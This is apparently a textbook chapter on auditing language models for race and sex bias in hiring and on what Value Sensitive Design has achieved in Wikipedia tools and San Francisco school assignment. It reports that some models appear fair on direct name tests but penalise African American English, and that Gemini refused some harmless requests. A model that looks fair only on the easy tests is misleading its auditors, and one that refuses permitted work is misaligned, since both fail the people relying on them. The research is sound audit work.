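Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used a method that economists use to detect discrimination by employers. They created pairs of applicants for about 6,000 real American job advertisements. The applicants in each pair had the same education and work history and differed only in their names, which suggested a race or a sex. Each of 14 language models answered "yes" or "no" to inviting each applicant to a phone interview. The table shows the difference in "yes" rates, in percentage points, for four of the models.

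| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.1 | +1.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.1 (no clear gap) | +0.1 (no clear gap) |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White or male names. Every later model either favoured Black and female names or showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues see a reversal between generations, but they tested only one model from 2023, so their evidence about the older generation comes from a single model.

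Results also depend on what the model is asked. Keita and colleagues' five models estimated higher salaries for men, but the male and female versions differed in wording as well as names. The men were "decisive", for example, and the women "empathetic". They repeated the test with four of the models on 300 CVs, using the same wording for men and women. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models when they played a regular recruiter, but in only one when they played a senior expert. Stereotypically male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. An employer might therefore miss a pay gap by testing only the yes-or-no decision, or miss the effect of wording by testing only names.

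In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that telling a model to avoid bias, which had removed gaps in earlier, simpler tests, stopped working when they added realistic details such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. Keita and colleagues report in their review of the field that the gaps favoured Black and female candidates.

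Karvonen and Marks reduced these gaps by altering the model while it ran. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. They found directions in those numbers that track race and sex and cancelled them, so that less information about either reached the rest of the calculation. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. This looks more promising than asking the model to be fair, but it closely resembles an older method that turned out to hide much of the bias it was supposed to remove.

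### Removed, or hidden from direct questions?

The older method concerned word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by how far it points in the direction from "she" to "he":

bias of word *w* = **w** · (**he** − **she**)

They then removed this component from every word that isn't gendered by definition. In an invented example, each word has two numbers, the first for gender and the second for caring work. "Nurse" is (−0.6, 0.8), "receptionist" is (−0.6, 0.7) and "captain" is (0.6, −0.8). Setting the first number to zero gives (0, 0.8), (0, 0.7) and (0, −0.8). The formula now gives a bias of zero for all three words, but "nurse" and "receptionist" are still close together and far from "captain".

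Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) showed that word vectors can retain gender bias after correction. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words, as measured in the original vectors, and had a program sort the corrected vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction. A second program, trained on 1,000 corrected words, predicted the original gender of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy. Its accuracy was 97% on vectors from another research group, which had built the correction into training. Gonen and Goldberg chose strongly gendered words, so typical words would give lower figures, but a CV screener built on such vectors could still learn to prefer men.

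Many researchers suspect that the later training of language models works in the same superficial way. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises two studies that support this. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that models described African Americans favourably when a question mentioned race, but judged people negatively when their text was in African American English. The contrast was especially strong in models that had learned from human feedback. In 2025, Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests and mostly refused to agree with stereotypes, but made stereotyped associations when tested indirectly.

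In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about short descriptions of people, changing only the name. All 19 labeled people with Black names hireable more often than those with White names, by 3.1 points on average. For Arab names, the difference was 7.6 points. He then gave the models 15 short self-introductions, each in standard American English and in African American English with the same content. All 19 labeled the writer hireable less often when the introduction was in African American English, by 30.5 points on average.

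An auditor who tested only names would conclude that these models favour Black applicants. Törnberg argues that this is because developers correct what outsiders can easily check, such as by swapping "Emily" for "Lakisha". Some of the models' other judgements fit this explanation. Of 19 models, 18 rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by 6 points on average, though the difference was statistically significant in only seven.

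However, his dialect test lacked a third version in casual standard English. The African American versions used spellings such as "gon'" and dropped the final *g* of "-ing", which readers also take as signs of informality. It is therefore hard to say how much of the 30.5 points is a penalty for the dialect and how much is for informal writing in a job application.

There is also evidence that some bias has gone. Names on CVs are only an indirect cue to race, and GPT-5.4-mini treated them almost identically in thousands of pairs. Nadkarni and colleagues changed how a model interprets pronouns without telling it what to say about women. "Hiding" is therefore too strong a word for what has happened with names. It seems about right for dialect, or perhaps too generous, because anyone who tests for the dialect penalty can easily find it. A better experiment would test the same model on the same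 names and dialects before and after each stage of training, but few outsiders can do this because companies seldom release the earlier versions.

### When the correction goes too far

In February 2024, people noticed that Gemini, Google's AI assistant, drew Black and Asian soldiers when asked for German soldiers of 1943, and did much the same when asked for the founders of the United States. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. It restored the feature for some users that August.

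An image generator asked for "a chief executive" tends to draw White men, so Google had adjusted Gemini to show a range of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained that this tuning didn't exempt requests for which a range was plainly wrong, and that the model had separately become overcautious and refused some harmless requests. Users also reported that Gemini added ethnic descriptions to their requests before passing them to Imagen 2, the model that drew the pictures. Google's explanation didn't go into that detail, but either way the main fault lay in the layer Google had put on top of the image model, not in the training pictures.

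Varying the people shown in generated images is reasonable for a request such as "a chief executive", which leaves open who the person is, but absurd for "a German soldier in 1943", which largely determines how the person should look. A developer who corrects outputs needs a way to tell such requests apart, and should test the correction on historical and other specific requests as well as on the open ones it was designed for.

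In hiring, overcorrection is harder to see, because an interview invitation looks normal whoever receives it. Claude 3 Haiku's gap of 5.8 points in favour of women is about three times as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's gap in favour of men. Gao and colleagues consider neither direction acceptable, and a man whom a model rejects because of his name has much the same legal complaint as a woman would. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training that follows pretraining, which is plausible, but they compared finished models from different companies, so they couldn't isolate the effect of any one stage.

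### Testing a model that someone else trained

The firm can't correct its supplier's web pages, but it can run the test with paired CVs on its own files. It makes a male and a female version of each, submits both and counts the pairs in which the answers differ. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the man gets an interview and *c* the number in which only the woman does. Then

gap = (*b* − *c*) / number of pairs

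GPT-3.5-turbo invited only the White applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, which gives 510/24,024, or 2.1%. To check whether chance could explain a gap, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

A result above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if names made no difference. With the same rates of disagreement, the firm's 1,000 files would give about 40 pairs one way and 18 the other, for a result of 7.6. Its 200 relabelled files would give about 8 and 4, for a result of only 0.75, so the firm should use all 1,000. It can use files without trusted labels because two applicants who differ only in name should get the same answer, whatever the right answer is. But the test can't show whether the model recognises suitable women, so the firm still has to compare the model's answers with the assessors' 200 labels.

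The firm should look at *b* and *c* separately as well as at the gap. If each is 100, the gap is zero, yet 200 of the 1,000 decisions depended on a name. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a similar problem when they had four models write nearly a million summaries of CVs. The facts in the summaries hardly changed with the applicant's name, but the praise and criticism did, mostly in the extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, this made decisions unstable in both directions, which an audit of average gaps could miss.

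Names are only one cue, so the firm should repeat the test with women's clubs, career gaps and cover letters in different dialects. It should also use its real advertisement and instructions. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download and found that assertive wording in advertisements lowered women's scores. Cooperative wording partly reversed the effect, and the firm can reword its own advertisement in an afternoon.

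A customer should rerun all its bias tests whenever the supplier replaces the model. Between 2023 and 2026, the gap between White and Black names in OpenAI's models went from 2.1 points in favour of White names to 0.6 points in favour of Black names, and then to almost nothing. A customer who had tested the first version and adjusted for its bias would have been applying the wrong correction a year later.

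## What Value Sensitive Design has achieved when applied to algorithms

Every correction and test described so far depends on decisions that the firm made before it worked with the data, such as what to predict and which groups to compare. The firm used Value Sensitive Design (VSD) to make those decisions, which took about 150 hours of interviews. It wants to know whether this made its hiring less biased. Researchers have applied VSD to algorithms in several fields, but few of them built anything, and fewer still measured what happened to people afterwards.

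### Recruiting Wikipedia editors

The best-documented project concerns Wikipedia's volunteers, who form groups called WikiProjects to look after articles on one subject, such as medicine or military history. Wikipedia once had about 2,157 of these groups, but only 506 were active by July 2017. In *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018) built a program that recommends new members to WikiProjects. Their method adapts VSD to algorithms in five steps. The designers learn what stakeholders value, build prototypes, agree with the community on how to test them, release and revise them, and evaluate the result. They evaluate whether people accept the algorithm and how it affects them, as well as its accuracy.

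The researchers identified three stakeholders: newcomers, the organisers who run WikiProjects, and Wikipedia as a whole. They posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 projects, and 59 members of 17 projects replied. They relied on earlier research to learn what newcomers wanted, rather than asking them directly.

The answers revealed two conflicts. Organisers preferred people with editing experience, while Wikipedia as a whole was losing beginners and needed to keep them. Some organisers also judged a newcomer's fit only by the subjects the person edited, although 15 years of records showed that newcomers with personal links to members did well too. The organisers were firm that they did not want a program to send invitations by itself.

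| What stakeholders wanted | What the researchers built |
|---|---|
| Organisers wanted to control invitations | The program only recommends people, and an organiser decides whom to invite |
| Organisers wanted experienced editors, and Wikipedia needed beginners | Separate rankings for people with 5 to 99 edits and people with 100 to 999, so that the second group can't crowd out the first |
| Stakeholders judged fit in different ways | Four algorithms, two based on interests and two on links with members |
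| After the first batch, organisers complained about vandals | A filter that removes editors whom Wikipedia has blocked, banned or warned |
| Organisers found the explanations unhelpful | New explanations of why each person might be useful to the project |

Over six months the researchers sent out 385 recommendations, and 16 organisers used the tool actively and sent 100 invitations. The most successful algorithm was also the simplest, a count of each person's recent edits to the project's articles. Organisers invited 47% of the people it recommended, compared with 16% to 28% for the other three. They invited 34% of experienced newcomers and 32% of inexperienced ones. (These rates probably cover only the recommendations that organisers rated, since 100 out of 385 is 26%.)

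The nearly equal invitation rates amount to demographic parity between beginners and experienced newcomers. But nobody ran a version with a single ranking, so it is unclear how much the separate rankings contributed. The invitations also did not benefit both groups equally. The researchers compared each newcomer's edits to the project in the week before an invitation and the week after. Among experienced newcomers, editing fell by 62% for those who received nothing and by only 19% for those whom an organiser invited. Among inexperienced newcomers, whom the separate ranking was meant to protect, it fell by about 80% with or without an invitation. One of them replied that he or she couldn't find the project's page.

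Even the gain for experienced newcomers is uncertain because, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, organisers may have picked people who would have kept editing anyway. Experienced newcomers whom an organiser invited kept 81% of their activity, while those whom the program recommended but nobody invited kept 33%. If organisers invited about a third of those recommended, the recommended group as a whole kept roughly 49% (0.34 × 81% + 0.66 × 33%), compared with 38% for the group that received nothing. That 11-point difference could easily be chance. Standard invitations from the researchers, sent to suitable newcomers chosen at random, had no detectable effect. A personal invitation from an organiser may make the difference, or organisers may be good at spotting who will stay.

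These comparison groups test the invitations, not the design method. To test the method, the researchers would have needed to compare their tool with one built by a team that had consulted nobody.

### Wikipedia's quality scores

ORES, another Wikipedia system, went online in 2015. Its models predict the quality of edits and articles, and volunteers' tools use the scores to pick out edits that a person should check. A false positive is a good edit wrongly flagged as damaging, and its author may see it removed within seconds. For *Keeping Community in the Loop*, Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020) interviewed 16 people who build, study or use these tools.

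The interviewees shared five values. They wanted ORES to save volunteers' effort, leave final decisions to people, support different ways of working, encourage newcomers and underrepresented groups, and help the community trust both its members and its algorithms. The researchers had expected stakeholder groups to disagree but found no obvious conflict between them. However, the values conflicted with each other. Removing bad edits at once saves effort but discourages beginners who meant well. One developer suggested waiting in such cases, because a formatting error that stays up for an hour does little harm.

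One of these conflicts concerned the choice of features. ORES uses an editor's registration status and experience to assess edits. Most poor edits come from new and unregistered users, so the model may learn to rate all edits by these users as suspect. Aaron Halfaker, who created ORES, had refused to add another informative feature, the warnings an editor had received from other people. He estimated that leaving it out almost doubled the number of edits that reviewers had to check. Designers rarely state the drawback of a fairness decision so clearly. But Halfaker had made this decision before the interviews, so it can't be credited to VSD.

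ORES also caused harm through a use its creator hadn't intended. A developer built a program called Patrobot for the Spanish Wikipedia that undid any edit with an ORES vandalism score above one-half. At that setting, three-quarters of its removals were mistakes, so a score above one-half did not mean that an edit was probably vandalism. Patrobot ran for weeks because the community had no way to switch it off.

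Smith and colleagues made 25 recommendations. They also suggested letting a community ask for a particular kind of model, such as one that protects newcomers while keeping the overall error rate below 10%. They did not build this or measure whether newcomers fared better. Halfaker co-wrote the paper and was also an interviewee, though he took no part in the analysis. The paper identifies only one of the 16 interviewees as a newcomer, although false positives hurt newcomers most.

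### School places in San Francisco

A system can fail even when its designers start with values that most people share. In 2011, San Francisco's school district adopted a new system for assigning pupils to schools, partly to reduce segregation. Families ranked the schools they wanted, schools gave priority to certain children, and a fixed rule that used no training data assigned the places. By 2018 segregation had increased, and that December the school board voted to replace the system. In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Samantha Robertson, Tonya Nguyen and Niloufar Salehi used VSD to work out what had gone wrong.

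The researchers took the district's values from its policy documents: a transparent process, equity and diversity, good schools, and a sense of community. They compared these values with evidence from 13 interviews with parents, 128 Reddit posts and the records of 4,594 children who applied for kindergarten in 2017. The groups given priority included children from areas where schools had the lowest test scores.

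| | Children with this priority | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Schools on the family's list, on average | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| Children who got their first choice | 96% | 58% |
| Pupils who met the English standard at the school the child joined, on average | 45.0% | 57.2% |

The rule strongly favoured disadvantaged children, judged by how often they got their first choice. They still joined schools with weaker results, because those were often the schools their families had listed. A parent without a car explained that she couldn't get a kindergartner with special needs up three blocks of hill in the rain. The priority did help some children join schools with better results than the average school in their neighbourhoods (45.0% against 31.6%). But the high rate of first choices didn't measure equity, much as the hospital algorithm predicted costs accurately but missed people's needs.

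The researchers argue that designers who talked to parents early might have noticed these obstacles. That is plausible, but their own study shows how hard it would have been to reach the families whom the priority was meant to help. They recruited through online parenting groups. Of the 12 parents who described their backgrounds, none was Black, only one had a low income, and all lived in a household with a university graduate. The researchers acknowledge that the families the priority was meant for are nearly absent from the interviews. They recommend changes such as clearer information about schools and easier appeals, but did not test them. The board had voted to replace the rule before the study began, so the vote is not evidence that VSD works.

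### Hiring, health and chatbots since 2025

Recent projects mostly stop after collecting values. In their study of job seekers' posts, He and colleagues sorted the complaints into four themes: discrimination over personal attributes (including some that the law doesn't protect), biased interactions, misreadings of qualifications, and employers' greater power. They then derived proposals for each stage of hiring, such as hiding visual features that could reveal an applicant's group and making job recommendations fair to applicants as well as employers. They present this as a conceptual foundation for others to build and evaluate. The study gives the firm ideas for its form, but no evidence that any of them would change who gets hired.

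Health researchers have rarely used the full method. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026), a study of AI recording in children's emergency care, cites a review of work that combined VSD, AI and healthcare. The reviewers screened 819 articles and found only nine that engaged meaningfully with VSD. The count depends on what they considered meaningful, but the literature would probably still be small under a different standard. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025) goes further than most projects. Its researchers linked the values of people who had lived with depression to harms that a chatbot might cause, and produced a checklist for reducing those harms. Developers could already use the checklist, but finding out whether it makes chatbots safer would require following the people who use them.

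*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) studied people's views on system prompts, the instructions that companies write to steer a chatbot and that users normally don't see. Participants read prompts on three topics, chose up to five of thirteen VSD values as the most important for each topic, and explained why. They later rated all thirteen values for the prompts as a whole. They also divided 100 points among possible benefits and another 100 among possible risks. Consulting people about system prompts seems sensible, because a company can change them much more easily than its training data. However, the ready-made list of values may have narrowed participants' answers.

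### What fairness research takes from VSD

Simon and colleagues argued in 2020 that computer scientists often cite VSD when they write about fairness but adopt only parts of it. They look mainly for preexisting bias and neglect technical and emergent bias. They tend to present a formula for fairness as a solution and play down how much people disagree about fairness. They overlook people who never use the system. They also concentrate on the algorithm and neglect the conditions around it, as the firm would if it corrected its model but ignored why women with children have career gaps. Simon and colleagues recommend bringing philosophers, lawyers and social scientists into the work, as VSD has encouraged from the start.

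The complaint about preexisting bias is weaker than it was. G-AUDIT looked for technical shortcuts, and other researchers have retested models on records from after the pandemic, which is one way to look for emergent bias. But Yurrita and colleagues found in 2022 that most audits measured a system against fixed standards and took little account of changing practices or long-term effects. They also found that these audits relied on machine-learning specialists, who can miss problems that appear only in use.

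The point about non-users holds almost completely. Equal opportunity, predictive parity and the other standard criteria count only people who are in the data. They leave out the 200 qualified women who never applied to the firm and the team that will work with whoever gets the job. The proposal by He and colleagues to examine the applicant pool is an exception. VSD researchers also have trouble including non-users, since the studies of Wikipedia barely reached people who had given up editing.

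Parts of VSD can be useful on their own. Data statements, for example, can help developers who never interview anyone. But it is a problem when a company adopts VSD's vocabulary and skips the interviews that might have changed its plans.

VSD researchers have the opposite weakness, since much of their work discusses values at length but leaves programmers to guess what to change. In *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design*, Chen and Zhu (2019) acknowledge that nobody has a good guide for translating particular values into technical choices, such as correcting the data or adjusting the model's outputs. The firm had the same problem. It could not tell from "a fair hearing" whether to reweigh its files or relabel them, and it needed the audit to decide.

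### Which values should win

VSD helped the firm describe the conflict between the employer's wish to save time and the applicants' wish for a fair hearing, but it did not settle whether 30 hours of reading was enough. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that VSD has no ethical theory for settling such questions. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren later argued that designers need such a theory to tell moral values from mere preferences, and recommended adding one to VSD.

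Defenders of VSD can reply that it leaves designers free to bring their own ethical theory, and that a built-in one would drive away everyone who rejects it. A theory would probably not help the firm much either, because its managers are no more likely to agree on one than on a number of hours. A utilitarian might weigh the hours saved against the harm to the 380 applicants whose rejections nobody reads. Someone who believes in a right to a hearing might say that the firm owes each of those applicants a reader, however many hours that takes.

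Law is more useful here. Aizenberg and van den Hoven start from human rights, and discrimination law binds the firm whatever its managers believe. These rules set a minimum but don't rank the options that meet it. To choose among those options, the firm has to give its reasons in writing and let other people challenge them. Value Sensitive Design lacks a way to rank them, as do most other design methods.

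A related objection is that Friedman and Kahn presented their list of values, which includes privacy, trust, autonomy and freedom from bias, as universal. Smith and colleagues report that in 2012 Michael Muller and Alan Borning, who had helped develop VSD, urged designers to find out who holds a value in a given place and what they mean by it, and to look for values that nobody has listed. The interviews about ORES support this advice, because they revealed values, such as supporting different ways of working and welcoming newcomers, that don't clearly correspond to anything on Friedman and Kahn's list.

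Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel took the opposite approach in 2021. They recommended starting AI projects from a set of principles, drawn partly from the work of an EU expert group, because the people affected may not know which problems are typical of AI. For example, an applicant who has never heard of proxies is unlikely to complain about them. The two positions are compatible if the firm interviews people first and then uses the principles to check for anything they missed.

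### Who gets asked, and who can stop the project

The people who run a VSD project choose whom to consult, and the people easiest to reach are rarely those with the most to lose. Zhu and colleagues surveyed organisers, Smith and colleagues spoke mostly to experienced members of the community, and the San Francisco researchers reached graduates. In the least demanding version of VSD, researchers consult nobody. Chen and Zhu took this approach to a tool that draws a class's online discussion as a network, with the quietest students at the edge, where classmates can notice them. They suggested letting students hide their names from one another. They call this desk exercise a "lite" use of VSD and say their ideas need further investigation, including among students.

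Researchers have found partial remedies. Smith and colleagues posted a draft of their findings on a Wikipedia forum, where editors confirmed the five values and stressed that people must make the final decisions. But a beginner whose first edit was removed probably doesn't read that forum. Yurrita and colleagues recommend explaining a system to each group in a form that suits that group, since an applicant can't judge a model from its source code. Zhu and colleagues do not settle how to combine the views of many people who take part to different degrees. The firm could pay rejected applicants for their time and record how many declined, so that outsiders can see who is missing.

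A more serious worry is that consultation can make a bad project look respectable. In 2019 Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin published a satire about an algorithm that selects old people for a company to grind into nutritious slurry. In it, they make the algorithm fairer, more accountable and more transparent, but the company still grinds people up. They were satirising checklists for ethical algorithms, but a VSD project could go wrong in the same way if its designers asked people only how they would like the system to work.

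In principle, VSD allows designers to conclude that they should build nothing, and *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* likewise urges them to accept refusal as a legitimate response to technology. But none of the main projects here ended with a decision not to build. The people who have stopped algorithms have usually been outside the design team. Smith and colleagues mention St. Paul, Minnesota, where the city, county and public schools planned to use pupils' data to predict which children were at high risk of delinquency. These agencies had not consulted residents, and public protest ended the plan.

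Wikipedia is unusual because its community has some power over researchers. Its rules forbid disruptive research, and anyone who breaks them can lose the right to edit. Zhu and colleagues therefore published their plan early and let organisers sign up for themselves. Job applicants have no such power over an employer, and an invitation to comment is worth much less to people who can't say no. The employer should therefore give someone outside the project the authority to stop it.

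### Systems that change after release

VSD dates from a time when programmers wrote a system's rules by hand, so a designer who wanted privacy could add a privacy setting. *LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025) points out that a language model instead learns values from huge amounts of text and expresses them only with some probability. Umbrello and van de Poel also note that people may not understand how a system reached its conclusions, and that a system that keeps learning may drift from the values its designers built in. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) draws on their argument to call for closer attention to how AI systems learn values.

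Umbrello and van de Poel propose extending VSD over the system's whole life. Designers would release the system in small steps, test whether it is still consistent with the chosen values, and revise the design if it isn't. This is good advice, but it means a project has to fund VSD for as long as the system is in use, not only at the start.

Many systems, including the firm's model, don't learn continuously, but their surroundings still change. Patrobot did its damage because somebody put ORES's scores to a new use. The firm's rules for when to stop using its model serve the purpose Umbrello and van de Poel intend, as long as the people who check the results remember what the rules were meant to protect.

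### Changed designs and measured bias

VSD has changed the design of at least one working algorithm. None of the main projects measured whether it made an algorithm less biased.

| Project | Who took part | What changed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting Wikipedia editors, Zhu and colleagues | 59 members in the survey, 16 active organisers | Human control, separate rankings, filters, explanations | Ratings, invitations and edits, but no comparison with another design |
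| Wikipedia's quality scores, Smith and colleagues | 16 interviewees | Nothing reported; 25 recommendations | Nothing about the effect on newcomers |
| School places, *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* | 13 parents, plus posts and application records | Nothing; the board had already voted | How the old rule failed, not whether a new one works |
| Online hiring, He and colleagues | No direct participants; posts from a job forum | Nothing; proposals only | Job seekers' concerns |

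The strongest evidence comes from the first project, where organisers complained about vandals and the researchers added a filter, so the link between what people wanted and what the program did is easy to follow. That link has some value as evidence, but changing a design can reduce bias, increase it or leave it unchanged. A filter that removes anyone with a warning might shut out beginners who broke a rule by accident. Halfaker had left warnings out of ORES because he didn't want the model to judge people by other people's reactions.

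No published study appears to have compared bias in algorithms from teams that used VSD with bias in algorithms from similar teams that didn't, but such a study is feasible. A researcher could give 20 teams the same 1,000 files and randomly assign half the teams to interview stakeholders first. The other teams should get the same number of extra hours for technical work, or the study would partly measure the benefit of spending more time. Independent testers would then measure the gap in true positive rates between men and women for each team's model, using labels that no team had seen. If the gap typically varied by four percentage points from team to team, ten teams in each group would usually be enough to detect an average difference of about five points, but would often miss a difference of two.

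The firm can run a cheaper test by comparing the model it had planned before the interviews with the one it designed afterwards. The earlier model would have predicted the recruiters' marks and counted only unbroken years of employment. The firm can train both and compare their errors on the assessors' 200 files. This comparison somewhat favours the new model, because the assessors' written criteria came out of the same consultation as its design. For a more independent result, the firm could interview some applicants from each model's list without telling the interviewers which model had chosen them.

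Even if the new model clearly performed better, that would not prove the firm needed the interviews, because a good statistical audit might have exposed the recruiters' errors for less money. But an audit of the files would not have covered the people who gave up on the firm's form.
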